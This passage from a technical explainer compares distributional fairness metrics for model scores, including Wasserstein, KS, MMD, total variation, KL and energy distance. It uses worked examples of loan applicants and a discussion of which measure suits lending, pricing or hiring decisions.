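*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) takes the opposite view and lists sensitivity to scale among the properties that a measure should have. In its income example, if everyone in one group earns $50,000 and everyone in the other earns $50,001, W1 is $1, while KS is 1, the same as if the difference were $50,000. The disagreement is about what the score is for, since its units matter to the people concerned when it is a price or a wage but are arbitrary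 when it only ranks applicants.

Becker and colleagues proposed a version of W1 for rankings. It averages the threshold gap over all thresholds, giving more weight to thresholds where more people score. This is the same as replacing each score with the person's rank in the whole population, as a fraction, and calculating W1 from the ranks. Group A's four applicants rank third to sixth out of eight, and group B's rank first, second, seventh and eighth. To match group B's ranks, each applicant in group A has to move two places, so the rank-based distance is 2/8, or 0.25.

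The choice of how to weight thresholds can reverse a comparison. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared men's and women's scores separately among high earners and among everyone else. The gap was larger among high earners when all thresholds had equal weight (0.161 against 0.118), but smaller when thresholds were weighted by population (0.107 against 0.164). Population weighting gave more weight to gaps at low thresholds because most people had low scores.

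When scores are tied, the rank-based version can depend on whether the bank approves people who score exactly at the threshold. Suppose group A makes up 90% of applicants and all its members score 0.5, while everyone in group B scores 0.6. A threshold drawn from the applicants' scores is 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 0.6 with probability 0.1. If the bank approves people at the threshold, the selection rates differ only when the threshold is 0.6, and the average gap is 0.1. If the bank rejects them, the rates differ only when the threshold is 0.5, and the average gap is 0.9.

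Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, use the stricter rule, under which people exactly at the threshold do not qualify. They proved that the rank formula still holds with ties if a person's rank is the share of the population with strictly lower scores. Ties do not cause this problem for ordinary W1, because a single threshold does not affect an average over a continuous range of thresholds.

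### Weighting the thresholds likely to be used

Ordinary W1 gives a threshold of 0.05 as much weight as a threshold of 0.65, though few lenders would approve nearly everyone. Franks and Miroshnikov observe that developers often have some idea of which thresholds are likely, even when nobody has chosen one. They define a broader family of measures that average the gap using a probability distribution over thresholds. If that distribution has density w, the measure is

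∫ |F0(t) − F1(t)| w(t) dt.

Suppose the bank expects to set its threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. For the eight applicants, the threshold gap is 0 between 0.50 and 0.55, one quarter between 0.55 and 0.60, and one half between 0.60 and 0.70. The weighted average is 0.3125, slightly above the ordinary W1. The weighted average would be 0.5 if the bank expected a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0 if it expected one between 0.45 and 0.55.

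Weighting all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally gives W1, and putting all the weight on one threshold gives the gap at that threshold. KS is an upper limit on the weighted average gap for any choice of weights, so it suits an auditor who doesn't know which threshold the bank will use and wants to prepare for the worst case.

The weighted average is also a W1 distance between people's chances of approval. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, an applicant who scores 0.55 has a 25% chance and one who scores 0.60 has a 50% chance. The chances in group A are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.50, and those in group B are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Matching the two groups' chances in order gives differences of 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.50, which again average 0.3125.

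Rescaling the scores changes W1 because stretching part of the scale has the same effect as giving more weight to the thresholds in that part. A developer who reports ordinary W1 therefore chooses how to weight the thresholds by choosing a scale.

A weighted average of zero, such as the one for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, guarantees parity only where the weights are positive.

Franks and Miroshnikov also allow other ways of comparing the two selection rates, such as the absolute difference between their logarithms. This difference depends on the ratio of the rates, so it is closer to the four-fifths rule. It is infinite when only one of the rates is zero, as in the example at thresholds above 0.60 and up to 0.90.

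### W2 and large moves

Some researchers use W2, which squares the moves before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

W2 = √( ∫₀¹ (Q0(u) − Q1(u))² du ).

For the eight applicants, W2 is about 0.276, almost the same as W1, because the four moves are similar in size. The two measures differ more when a few scores have to move a long way. Suppose two groups of 100 have the same scores, except that the top score is 0.5 higher in one group than in the other. W1 is 0.005 and W2 is 0.05. If every score had to move by 0.005 instead, both would be 0.005.

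W2 is never smaller than W1. For scores between 0 and 1, it is also at most the square root of W1, because no score moves by more than 1 and squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. So if either distance approaches zero, the other does too.

W2 has a simple formula when both groups' scores are normally distributed:

W2² = (m0 − m1)² + (σ0 − σ1)²,

where m0 and m1 are the means and σ0 and σ1 the standard deviations. The formula separates a difference in averages from a difference in spread. For the two normal distributions in the previous section, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the mean gap is 0 and W2 is 1. For other distributions, the right-hand side is a lower limit on W2², known as the Gelbrich bound, which Ye and colleagues use in optimisation.

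*Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2023) measures unfairness by the largest W2 distance between any two groups. Its model allows groups to differ in both mean and spread. For example, an employer might pay men and women different hourly wages as well as different base salaries, so the pay gap would depend on hours worked.

W2 cannot be interpreted as an average threshold gap, so *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) uses W1 to measure the disparity in selection rates and W2 to construct an intermediate distribution between the groups. Averaging the squared threshold gaps gives another measure, half the energy distance.

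### Finding where the gap lies and whom it favours

W1 and KS are never negative, so neither shows which group has the advantage. An auditor can find out by plotting the signed gap (group A's selection rate minus group B's) against the threshold. For the eight applicants, the curve is above zero at thresholds between 0.10 and 0.45 and below zero between 0.55 and 0.90. KS is the curve's greatest distance from zero, and W1 is the area between the curve and zero.

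Becker and colleagues report W1 together with the share of the area on each side. Here each share is 50%. If the shares were 95% and 5%, nearly all of W1 would come from thresholds where the same group has the higher selection rate, though these need not be most of the thresholds. Which group benefits also depends on what people are selected for. A higher selection rate helps a group if the bank is granting loans but harms it if a court is using the score to detain people.

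In one experiment, Becker and colleagues trained two logistic regressions on the German Credit dataset, one with sex as an input and one without, and compared men's and women's scores among borrowers in the good-risk class. With sex included, the rank-based distance was 0.083, and 99% of it was to women's disadvantage. Without sex, it was 0.048, and 93% of it was in women's favour. The totals alone show that the gap shrank, but not that its direction reversed. The second gap was small enough to be due to chance, though, so the result is weak evidence that the second model favoured women.

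The transport plan shows how far apart the scores of people with the same rank in each group are. To match group B, the two lower scores in group A would have to fall by 0.30 and 0.25, and the two higher scores would have to rise by 0.25 and 0.30. These changes also show how far apart the bank's thresholds would have to be to equalise selection rates. For example, the bank could approve only the top applicant in each group by using thresholds of 0.60 for group A and 0.90 for group B, which differ by the same 0.30 that group A's top score would have to rise.

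## Maximum mean discrepancy, total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Like W1 and KS, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and total variation (TV) compare the groups' averages of certain functions of the score, but they use different functions. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) instead uses the ratio of the two groups' densities at each score.

### A common form for the distances

An integral probability metric is the largest difference between two groups' averages over a chosen family of functions f:

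sup |E[f(S) | G = A] − E[f(S) | G = B]| over all f in the family.

Statisticians call each member of the family a test function. If a function equals 1 at or above a threshold and 0 below it, its average is the selection rate, so the family of all such step functions gives KS. The family of functions with a slope of at most 1 gives W1. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes the two weaker measures similarly, as gaps in the average of a single function.

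| Measure | Test functions | Value for the eight applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | the score itself | 0 |
| Threshold gap at 0.5 | one step, at 0.5 | 0 |
| W1 | all functions with a slope of at most 1 | 0.275 |
| KS | a step at every threshold | 0.5 |
| TV | all functions with values between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| MMD | functions that a kernel rates as smooth enough | depends on the kernel |

Adding functions to a family can only raise the maximum. Every step function has values between 0 and 1, so KS cannot exceed TV. For scores between 0 and 1, this extends the earlier chain of inequalities:

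mean gap ≤ W1 ≤ KS ≤ TV.

Kong and colleagues use these metrics to check encoded data before anyone trains a predictor on it. An encoder converts each person's features into a list of numbers, which other developers later use to train predictors. If a predictor belongs to the family of test functions, its mean gap cannot exceed the metric. If a predictor is only known to be always within κ of some test function, the limit is the metric plus 2κ. Their theorem covers continuous attributes such as age, but the same argument works for two groups.

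### Test functions as utilities

Rychener and colleagues interpret test functions as utilities. To support this, they imagine you judging a model before you are born, without knowing your features, your group or what you will want from a score. You would call the model fair to within ε if, for every utility function you might have, the two groups' expected utilities differed by at most ε. This is the same as requiring the integral probability metric to be at most ε.

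KS, W1 and TV are each zero exactly when a model satisfies distributional parity, but they give different measures of how unfair other models are. Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective conceptual reason to prefer KS, and they choose between metrics on computational grounds.

The argument is weaker when a family contains utilities that nobody is likely to have. For the eight applicants, the W1 of 0.275 comes from the test function |s − 0.5|, which averages 0.075 in group A and 0.35 in group B. As a utility, this function would describe an applicant who likes a score of 0.1 as much as one of 0.9. If the family contained only functions that never fall as the score rises, the largest difference would be 0.1375. A person who values only the part of a score above 0.5 would have such a utility. In general, restricting W1 in this way gives the larger of the two areas between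 the cumulative curves instead of their sum.

The same problem is worse for TV, because its family of functions includes the utility of someone who benefits only from scores of exactly 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. The step functions used in KS never decrease, so each could describe a loan applicant facing a threshold.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD uses a family of test functions fixed by a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two scores are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

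k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ, called the bandwidth, sets how quickly it falls.

The test functions are weighted sums of bumps, f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …, and limits of such sums. The squared size of f is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j, which is never negative for a valid kernel. MMD uses only functions with a size of at most 1. This restriction favours smooth functions, because a function that rises and falls within a small fraction of the bandwidth needs large weights of opposite signs.

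No search over functions is necessary. Let S and S′ be two independent scores from group A, and T and T′ two from group B. Then

MMD² = E[k(S, S′)] + E[k(T, T′)] − 2E[k(S, T)].

The formula comes from replacing each person's score with a bump-shaped function centred on that score, then averaging these functions within each group. MMD is the size of the difference between the two average functions, and squaring it gives the three terms. The best test function is this difference rescaled to size 1.

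For the eight applicants and a bandwidth of 0.1, the average similarity is 0.645 within group A, 0.402 within group B and 0.024 between the groups. The within-group averages include each applicant's similarity to themselves, which is 1. MMD² is therefore 0.997, and MMD is just under 1.

### Which kernels detect every difference

MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) gives two kernels for which this happens. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD is the gap in means, which is zero for the eight applicants. With k(x, y) = (1 + xy)², MMD depends only on the means and variances. It is then 0.119 for the eight applicants, but it is still zero for distributions that differ in other ways and have the same mean and variance.

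For example, suppose half of group A scores 0.4 and the other half scores 0.6. In group B, one eighth scores 0.3, three quarters score 0.5 and one eighth scores 0.7. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, so this second kernel gives an MMD of zero. At a threshold of 0.55, the bank approves 50% of group A and 12.5% of group B.

A kernel is characteristic if zero MMD implies equal distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, and so is the Laplacian kernel, which falls exponentially with the distance |x − y|. For a continuous, bounded kernel that depends only on x − y, MMD² is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the groups' averages of waves of every frequency, with weights that depend on the kernel. Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that such a kernel is characteristic exactly when every interval of frequencies has a positive total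 weight.

A characteristic kernel can also be the wrong choice when the goal is only equal means. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, point out that common dependence penalties push predictions towards full independence even in this case. Their method instead penalises the variance of the groups' average predictions. For two groups, this variance is π(1 − π) times the squared mean gap, where π is one group's share of the population.

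### The effect of bandwidth

Although every Gaussian kernel is characteristic, the value of MMD depends heavily on the bandwidth. If everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51, the formula reduces to

MMD² = 2 − 2 exp(−0.02² / (2σ²)).

| Bandwidth σ | Groups at 0.49 and 0.51 | Eight applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 1.315 | 0.707 |

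At a bandwidth of 0.1, the scores 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical and MMD is small. At 0.01, they are two bandwidths apart and MMD is close to its maximum for a Gaussian kernel, √2 (about 1.414). The smaller bandwidth reverses the ranking of the two examples, so an auditor could make either model look worse by choosing the bandwidth.

With a very wide bandwidth, MMD is approximately the mean gap divided by σ, and it shrinks towards zero for any pair of groups. MMD can measure sample size instead if the bandwidth is very narrow. At a bandwidth of 0.01, the similarity between scores of 0.40 and 0.45 is 0.000004, so applicants have almost no similarity to anyone else, even in their own group. The MMD of 0.707 is √(1/4 + 1/4), which depends only on the number of people in each group. Two groups of 1,000 would have an MMD of about 0.045 if all their scores were many bandwidths apart.

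Sriperumbudur and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions on the kernel, the MMD between two different distributions can be arbitrarily close to zero. They added sine waves to a density, drew 1,000 values each from the original and altered distributions, and repeated this 100 times. The average estimate of MMD² fell towards zero as the waves became narrower. The test functions that would detect narrow waves are jagged and so have a large size, which means MMD gives them little weight. For the previous section's comparison of evenly spread scores with a density of ten full waves, MMD is about 0.023 at a bandwidth of 0.1.

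A small MMD does not rule out a large gap at one threshold. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the MMD is only 0.02 at a bandwidth σ of 1, but the KS is 1. MMD is more closely linked to W1. Moving a score by d changes its Gaussian bump by at most d/σ, so MMD is never larger than W1/σ. For scores in a bounded range, Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that if the MMD of a series of models tends to zero, so do W1 and the mean gap. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a particular MMD value cannot be converted into a limit on the mean gap.

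One remedy, proposed by Sriperumbudur and colleagues, is to calculate MMD for many bandwidths and report the largest value. The choice of bandwidth may matter less in training. *FairSplit* (2026) uses a related kernel measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, as a training penalty. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, five Gaussian bandwidths between 2 and 10 reduced the demographic parity gap by 53% to 65% compared with ordinary training. A Laplacian kernel reduced it by 33% at the same penalty strength. These bandwidths differ by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 100 in the table above. A penalty also only has to push the model in the right direction, while an audit needs values that can be compared between models.

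### Energy distance

Energy distance avoids the choice of bandwidth. It is twice the integral of the squared threshold gap:

energy distance = 2 ∫ (F0(t) − F1(t))² dt.

With the same threshold gaps and widths used for W1, the eight applicants' energy distance is 2 × (0.3 × 1/16 + 0.4 × 1/4) = 0.2375. Some authors call half this quantity the Cramér distance.

An equivalent formula uses only distances between people's scores:

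energy distance = 2E|S − T| − E|S − S′| − E|T − T′|.

On average, the scores of an applicant from group A and one from group B are 0.35 apart. The average distance is 0.0875 within group A and 0.375 within group B, again including the zero distance between each applicant's score and itself. The formula gives 2 × 0.35 − 0.0875 − 0.375 = 0.2375.

This resembles the formula for MMD, with distances in place of similarities. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proved that energy distance corresponds exactly to MMD with a kernel built from distances. For non-negative scores, one such kernel is the smaller of the two scores, k(x, y) = min(x, y), and energy distance is then twice MMD². Rychener and colleagues train models against both measures, partly because small batches of data give unbiased gradients for them.

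The test functions for energy distance lie between those of W1, which limits the slope everywhere, and KS, which allows a sudden jump. The square root of energy distance is the integral probability metric for functions whose squared slope integrates to at most 2, so a function may be steep over a short interval. For the groups at 0.49 and 0.51, the best function has a slope of 10 between the two scores and is flat elsewhere. It rises by 0.2, which is the square root of the energy distance, so the energy distance is 0.04.

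For scores between 0 and 1,

2 · W1² ≤ energy distance ≤ 2 · KS · W1.

The lower limit holds because the average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap. The upper limit holds because no gap is larger than KS. For the eight applicants, the limits are 0.151 and 0.275. The gap in means is at most W1, so it is also at most the square root of half the energy distance.

The largest threshold gap needs the same extra condition as before. If at least one group's density never exceeds C, the triangle argument from the previous section, applied to squared gaps, gives

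KS ≤ (1.5 · C · energy distance)^(1/3).

With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group, an energy distance of 0.01 limits every threshold gap to about 0.25.

### Total variation and the area between densities

TV is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of scores. If the groups have densities f0 and f1, the set of all scores where f0 is larger achieves the maximum, and

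TV = ½ ∫ |f0(s) − f1(s)| ds.

Han and colleagues propose a fairness metric, the "area between probability density function curves" (ABPC), which is the same integral without the one half. ABPC is therefore twice TV and runs from 0 to 2. They also call it the total variation distance, as many authors do for the larger version. Rychener and colleagues define TV by sets of scores, but the test functions they list for it take values between −1 and 1, which would double it.

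The groups' approval rates differ by at most TV under any decision rule based only on the score and chance. Such a rule approves a person with score s with some probability q(s), and q is one of TV's test functions. Unlike the KS guarantee, this limit covers rules that favour lower scores or approve only people in certain bands. In the example with ten waves, TV is about 0.32, ten times the KS distance.

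TV also measures how well a person's group can be guessed from their score. If the groups are the same size, the best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. This is 66% for the ten waves and 100% for the eight applicants, whose two groups have no scores in common.

TV does not depend on how far apart scores are. Han and colleagues describe ABPC as a transport cost in which every move counts as 2, however short. Equivalently, TV is the smallest share of one group whose scores would have to change to match the other group. If everyone in group A scores 0.49, all their scores have to change whether everyone in group B scores 0.51 or 0.99, so TV is 1 in both cases, whereas W1 is much larger in the second.

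For the same reason, no invertible transformation of the scores changes TV. Han and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a company could not reduce ABPC by stretching or compressing the scale. But some invertible transformations scramble the order of the scores, so TV cannot show whether a group's scores are high or low. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change KS either, but KS does depend on the order of the scores.

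Calculating TV directly from lists of scores rarely works, because two samples from the same continuous distribution almost never share a score. Their TV is then 1 even though the model treats the groups identically. Han and colleagues first estimate each density by placing a small bump on every score and averaging the bumps, which again requires choosing a bandwidth.

TV also bounds MMD. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that MMD is at most twice TV if k(x, x) never exceeds 1. For the Gaussian kernel, which is never negative, the same argument lowers the bound to √2 × TV. MMD gives no useful upper bound on TV. The groups at 0.49 and 0.51 have a TV of 1 at every bandwidth, but their MMD can be 0.02 or less.

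### Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL is the average log ratio of one group's density to the other's:

KL(A‖B) = ∫ fA(s) log(fA(s) / fB(s)) ds.

The average is over members of group A. If a score is twice as common in group A as in group B, each member of group A with that score contributes log 2. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For yes-or-no decisions or scores grouped into bins, probabilities replace densities and a sum replaces the integral.

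KL is not symmetric. If a bank approves 50% of group A and 90% of group B, KL(A‖B) is 0.51 nats and KL(B‖A) is 0.37. An auditor who reports KL therefore has to state the direction.

KL(A‖B) is infinite if some members of group A have scores in a range where group B has none. If group A's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and group B's between 0 and 0.5, KL(B‖A) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(A‖B) is infinite. KL(A‖B) would still be infinite if only 1% of group A scored above 0.5, although TV could then be as low as 0.01.

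The eight applicants' scores have no densities, so an analyst would have to bin them. With two equal bins, each group has two applicants in each bin and KL is 0. With four equal bins, group A's counts are 0, 2, 2 and 0 and group B's are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so KL is infinite in both directions.

A common fix is to add a small number to every count. Adding one half makes the shares 1/12, 5/12, 5/12 and 1/12 in group A and 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 5/12 in group B, and KL becomes (2/3) log 5, or about 1.07 nats. Adding 0.1 instead gives 2.77 nats, and adding 1 gives 0.55. These results reflect the analyst's choices more than the model's scores.

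When KL is finite and small, it does give a guarantee. Pinsker's inequality states that

TV ≤ √(KL / 2),

with KL in nats and in either direction. The mean gap, W1 and KS are all at most TV, so the same limit applies to them. To guarantee that no threshold gap exceeds 5 percentage points, KL must be at most 0.005 nats. A KL of 2 or more guarantees nothing, because TV never exceeds 1.

KL belongs to the φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the ratio between two densities. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, proved that TV is the only non-trivial measure that is both a φ-divergence and an integral probability metric. A density ratio contains no information about the distance between scores, so KL would be infinite both for groups at 0.49 and 0.51 and for groups at 0.49 and 0.99. Of the integral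 probability metrics, W1 accounts for distance through the limit on slope, and MMD through the kernel. Sriperumbudur and colleagues recommend such metrics over φ-divergences for distributions that do not overlap.

This also matters in training, because an infinite penalty does not show which way to move the scores. In *AdapFair*, Huang, Tang and Chang (2024) chose Wasserstein distance for their fairness penalty and described an earlier method's KL penalty as less robust.

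### Mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Some relatives of KL are always finite for two groups. Mutual information compares each group with the whole population, whose scores cover both groups' ranges. If group A makes up a share π of the population and M is the population's score distribution, the mutual information between score and group is

π · KL(A‖M) + (1 − π) · KL(B‖M).

It is zero only under distributional parity and is symmetric between the groups. Its maximum is the entropy of group membership, which is log 2 (0.69 nats) for groups of equal size. With the eight applicants in four bins, it reaches this maximum without any added counts, because each bin contains members of only one group. With two bins, it is still zero.

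Mutual information depends on the groups' sizes as well as their scores. If group B makes up 1% of applicants and its scores never overlap with group A's, mutual information is only 0.056 nats, although each score reveals the applicant's group. A small value can therefore hide a total separation between a large group and a small one. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both terms gives a limit that allows for this:

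TV ≤ √(mutual information / (2π(1 − π))).

Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the dependence on group size by giving each group a weight of one half, whatever its real share. The bound then becomes TV ≤ √(2 · JS). Like KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores how close scores are. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the divergence is log 2, its maximum, and it is the same if the second group scores 0.99.

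### The Cauchy-Schwarz regularizer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a training penalty based on another comparison of densities:

CS = −log[ (∫ f0 f1)² / (∫ f0² · ∫ f1²) ].

The fraction is at most 1 by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and it equals 1 only when the densities are the same. The measure is symmetric, but it is infinite when the densities do not overlap. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the three average similarities that appear in MMD². If a and b are the averages within each group and c is the average between them, the estimate is log a + log b − 2 log c. MMD depends on the distance between the groups' average bump functions, while CS depends on the angle between them.

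With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate is finite but very sensitive to the kernel's bandwidth. For the eight applicants, it is about 6.1 at a bandwidth of 0.1 and about 400 at a bandwidth of 0.01.

Liu and colleagues proved that, for two normal distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz (CS) divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in either direction. When both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, CS is 0.22, while KL is 0.32 in one direction and 0.81 in the other. If the standard deviations are equal, CS and KL are identical. The paper presents CS as a tighter bound on unfairness, which is correct only if CS is an upper bound on the gap of interest.

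CS does not limit the mean gap or the threshold gap in this way. Suppose half of each group has scores spread evenly between 0.495 and 0.505. The rest of group A is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the rest of group B between 0.6 and 1. The mean gap is 0.3, and at a threshold of 0.55 the bank approves nobody in group A and half of group B. CS is only 0.05, because squaring the densities gives most of the weight to the narrow band that both groups share. KL is infinite in both directions. A kernel estimate with a wide bandwidth would blur the band and give a larger CS.

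The evidence for the regularizer is therefore experimental. Liu and colleagues tested it on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. They report that it did better than earlier penalties on measures of demographic parity and equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people with a positive true outcome), with competitive accuracy.

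## Choosing a measure

The measures in the previous sections can rank the same models differently. The right measure depends on how people will use the scores. A lender with one threshold, an insurer that sets prices and an employer that interviews only the top few applicants each need a different measure.

### Four patterns of difference

Four simple patterns show where the measures disagree. Each compares the scores of two groups, A and B.

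- Shift: group A's scores lie evenly between 0.2 and 0.7, and group B's between 0.3 and 0.8.
- Spread: group A's scores lie evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and group B's between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Top only: in both groups, 95% of scores lie evenly between 0 and 0.6. The other 5% of people all score 0.95 in group A and 0.65 in group B.
- Interleaved: each group has 50 equally common scores, which are the even hundredths from 0.00 to 0.98 in group A and the odd hundredths from 0.01 to 0.99 in group B.

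| Measure | Shift | Spread | Top only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Threshold gap at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold gap at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| W1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| W2 | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.067 | 0.01 |
| KS | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Energy distance | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
| MMD (Gaussian, bandwidth 0.1) | 0.272 | 0.546 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
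| TV | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.05 | 1 |
| KL(A‖B), nats | infinite | 1.10 | infinite | infinite |
| KL(B‖A), nats | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon, nats | 0.139 | 0.318 | 0.035 | 0.693 |

In Shift, every score in group A is 0.1 below the score at the same rank in group B, so the mean gap, W1 and W2 are all 0.1. Both groups' scores have a density of 2, so a shift of 0.1 moves 20% of a group across any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7.

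In Spread, one third of group B scores below 0.4 and nobody in group A does, so KS is one third. Another third of group B scores above 0.6, and again nobody in group A does, so TV is two thirds. KL(A‖B) is finite because group A's range lies inside group B's. It equals log 3, or 1.10, because group A's density in that range is three times group B's.

In Top only, 5% of scores have to move by 0.3, so W1 is 0.015. In Interleaved, every score has to move by 0.01, and at any threshold the groups differ by at most one person in 50. But the two groups share no scores, so TV and Jensen-Shannon divergence are at their maximum.

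W1 is the same for Shift and Spread, even though group B has the advantage throughout in Shift, while in Spread group A has the higher selection rate at thresholds below 0.5 and group B above. The mean gap distinguishes the two patterns. TV and Jensen-Shannon divergence are highest for Interleaved, while W1, KS, energy distance and MMD are lowest for it. KL is infinite in seven of its eight entries, so it cannot rank the patterns.

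For most purposes, the low values for Interleaved are the right ones, because a score difference of 0.01 rarely matters. The TV of 1 would matter only if someone could act on the exact score, for example by approving only people whose score is an even number of hundredths.

### Differences and ratios of selection rates

An auditor can compare two selection rates by subtracting them or by dividing the lower by the higher. The choice can change which threshold looks worse. In Shift, the difference is 20 percentage points at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, but the ratio falls as the threshold rises. It is 0.8 at a threshold of 0.3, where the rates are 80% and 100%, and 0.67 at 0.5. At 0.7 it is 0, because only members of group B are selected.

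The difference between two groups' selection rates must be small when few people qualify. If one group's rate is 2% and the other's is 1%, the gap is only one percentage point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to get a place. The ratio of the two rates, 0.5, shows this disparity better, but it is less stable, because one or two extra selections can change it a lot.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 98% of group A and 99% of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, but the ratio of refusal rates, 2% and 1%, is 0.5. The difference is one percentage point either way. Reporting each group's selection rate avoids the problem, since readers can work out whichever comparison they need.

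KS limits how low the ratio can fall only when selection rates are high enough. If the higher rate is r, the lower one is at least r − KS, so the ratio is at least 1 − KS/r. The ratio is therefore certain to be at least 0.8, the standard in the four-fifths rule, only when r is at least five times KS. Interleaved has a KS of 0.02, so its higher rate must be at least 10% to guarantee this. At a threshold of 0.93, its rates are 6% and 8%, so the ratio is 0.75, even though Interleaved is the mildest pattern by most measures.

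For the same reason, the lowest ratio over all possible thresholds is not a useful summary. It is 0 in all four patterns, because at some high threshold only one group still has members who qualify. A ratio needs a stated threshold or a realistic range of thresholds.

### A measure for each use

If the decision maker has one fixed threshold and people gain nothing from scoring further above it, the threshold gap at that value is the right measure. Distributional measures would count differences that change no decision. For a bank that lends at a threshold of 0.5, Spread, Top only and Interleaved all give equal approval rates across groups, whatever their W1 or TV.

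The threshold has to stay fixed, though. If the bank in Spread raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.55, it would approve 25% of group A and 42% of group B.

When the threshold may change, KS gives the largest gap that any single threshold could produce. An auditor who knows the plausible range of thresholds can instead take the largest gap within it. Over all thresholds, Spread is worse than Shift, with a KS of 0.333 against 0.2. But if the bank's threshold will always stay between 0.45 and 0.55, Shift is worse, with a largest gap of 0.2 against 0.167 in Spread. An average over the range suits a developer whose model many lenders will use with different thresholds, because it describes the typical lender. KS suits a regulator who wants a limit that holds for every lender.

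When the score is itself a price, a wage or a loan amount, disparity is best measured by W1 together with the mean gap, both in the units of the outcome. Suppose the scores are prices in hundreds of dollars. In Shift, members of group B pay $10 more on average, and W1 is also $10. In Spread, the groups pay the same on average but W1 is again $10, with prices in group B ranging from $20 to $80. KS and TV are poor choices here because they may not reflect the size of a price difference.

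W2 is useful if one large difference is worse than many small ones. In Top only, W1 is $1.50 and W2 is $6.71, because the whole difference falls on 5% of people, at $30 each.

Money may also be the wrong unit. Ye and colleagues compare the distributions of people's utilities, which need not always rise with the output. The dose of a drug, for example, can be too low or too high. A hospital would learn more from comparing how much patients in each group benefit than from comparing their doses.

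Selecting only a small share of top scorers needs a separate check. Suppose the two groups in Top only are the same size and an employer has places for 2.5% of all applicants. Everyone who gets a place scores 0.95 and belongs to group A. This is the most unequal outcome possible, but W1 is 0.015 and KS is 0.05. Because there are so few places and the groups are the same size, the gap in selection rates cannot exceed 5 percentage points. The employer should compare selection rates, and their ratio, at the score that fills the available places, and repeat this for each number of places it might offer.

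If recruiters read a shortlist from the top, its order matters too. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of scores, shortlists and ranks. They used language models to write résumés for 100 fictional candidates across five jobs, then produced nine variants with added signals of characteristics such as age, sex or disability. Score changes and retention on the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every variant, but results were borderline for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for ranking quality.

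Yashwant and colleagues conclude that an audit should not rely on one number. Their example is weak evidence of bias, because one of the borderline results was for the neutral version, which had no demographic signal. Their test also differs from demographic parity because it compares versions of the same résumé. A system could pass it and still select real groups of applicants at very different rates.

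When a model returns several outputs, such as a credit limit and an interest rate, comparing each output separately can miss a complete separation between groups. Suppose half of group A gets a high limit with a high rate and the other half gets a low limit with a low rate. In group B, half get a high limit with a low rate and half get a low limit with a high rate. Every measure on either output alone is zero, but only group B gets the best and worst offers.

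Energy distance and MMD extend easily to this case because their formulas need only distances or similarities between people. If we code each output as 0 for low and 1 for high and measure the straight-line distance between people's pairs of outputs, members of different groups are always 1 apart. Two people drawn from the same group are 0 or √2 apart with equal probability, so the energy distance is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. KS has no equally natural extension because it relies on putting people in a single order.

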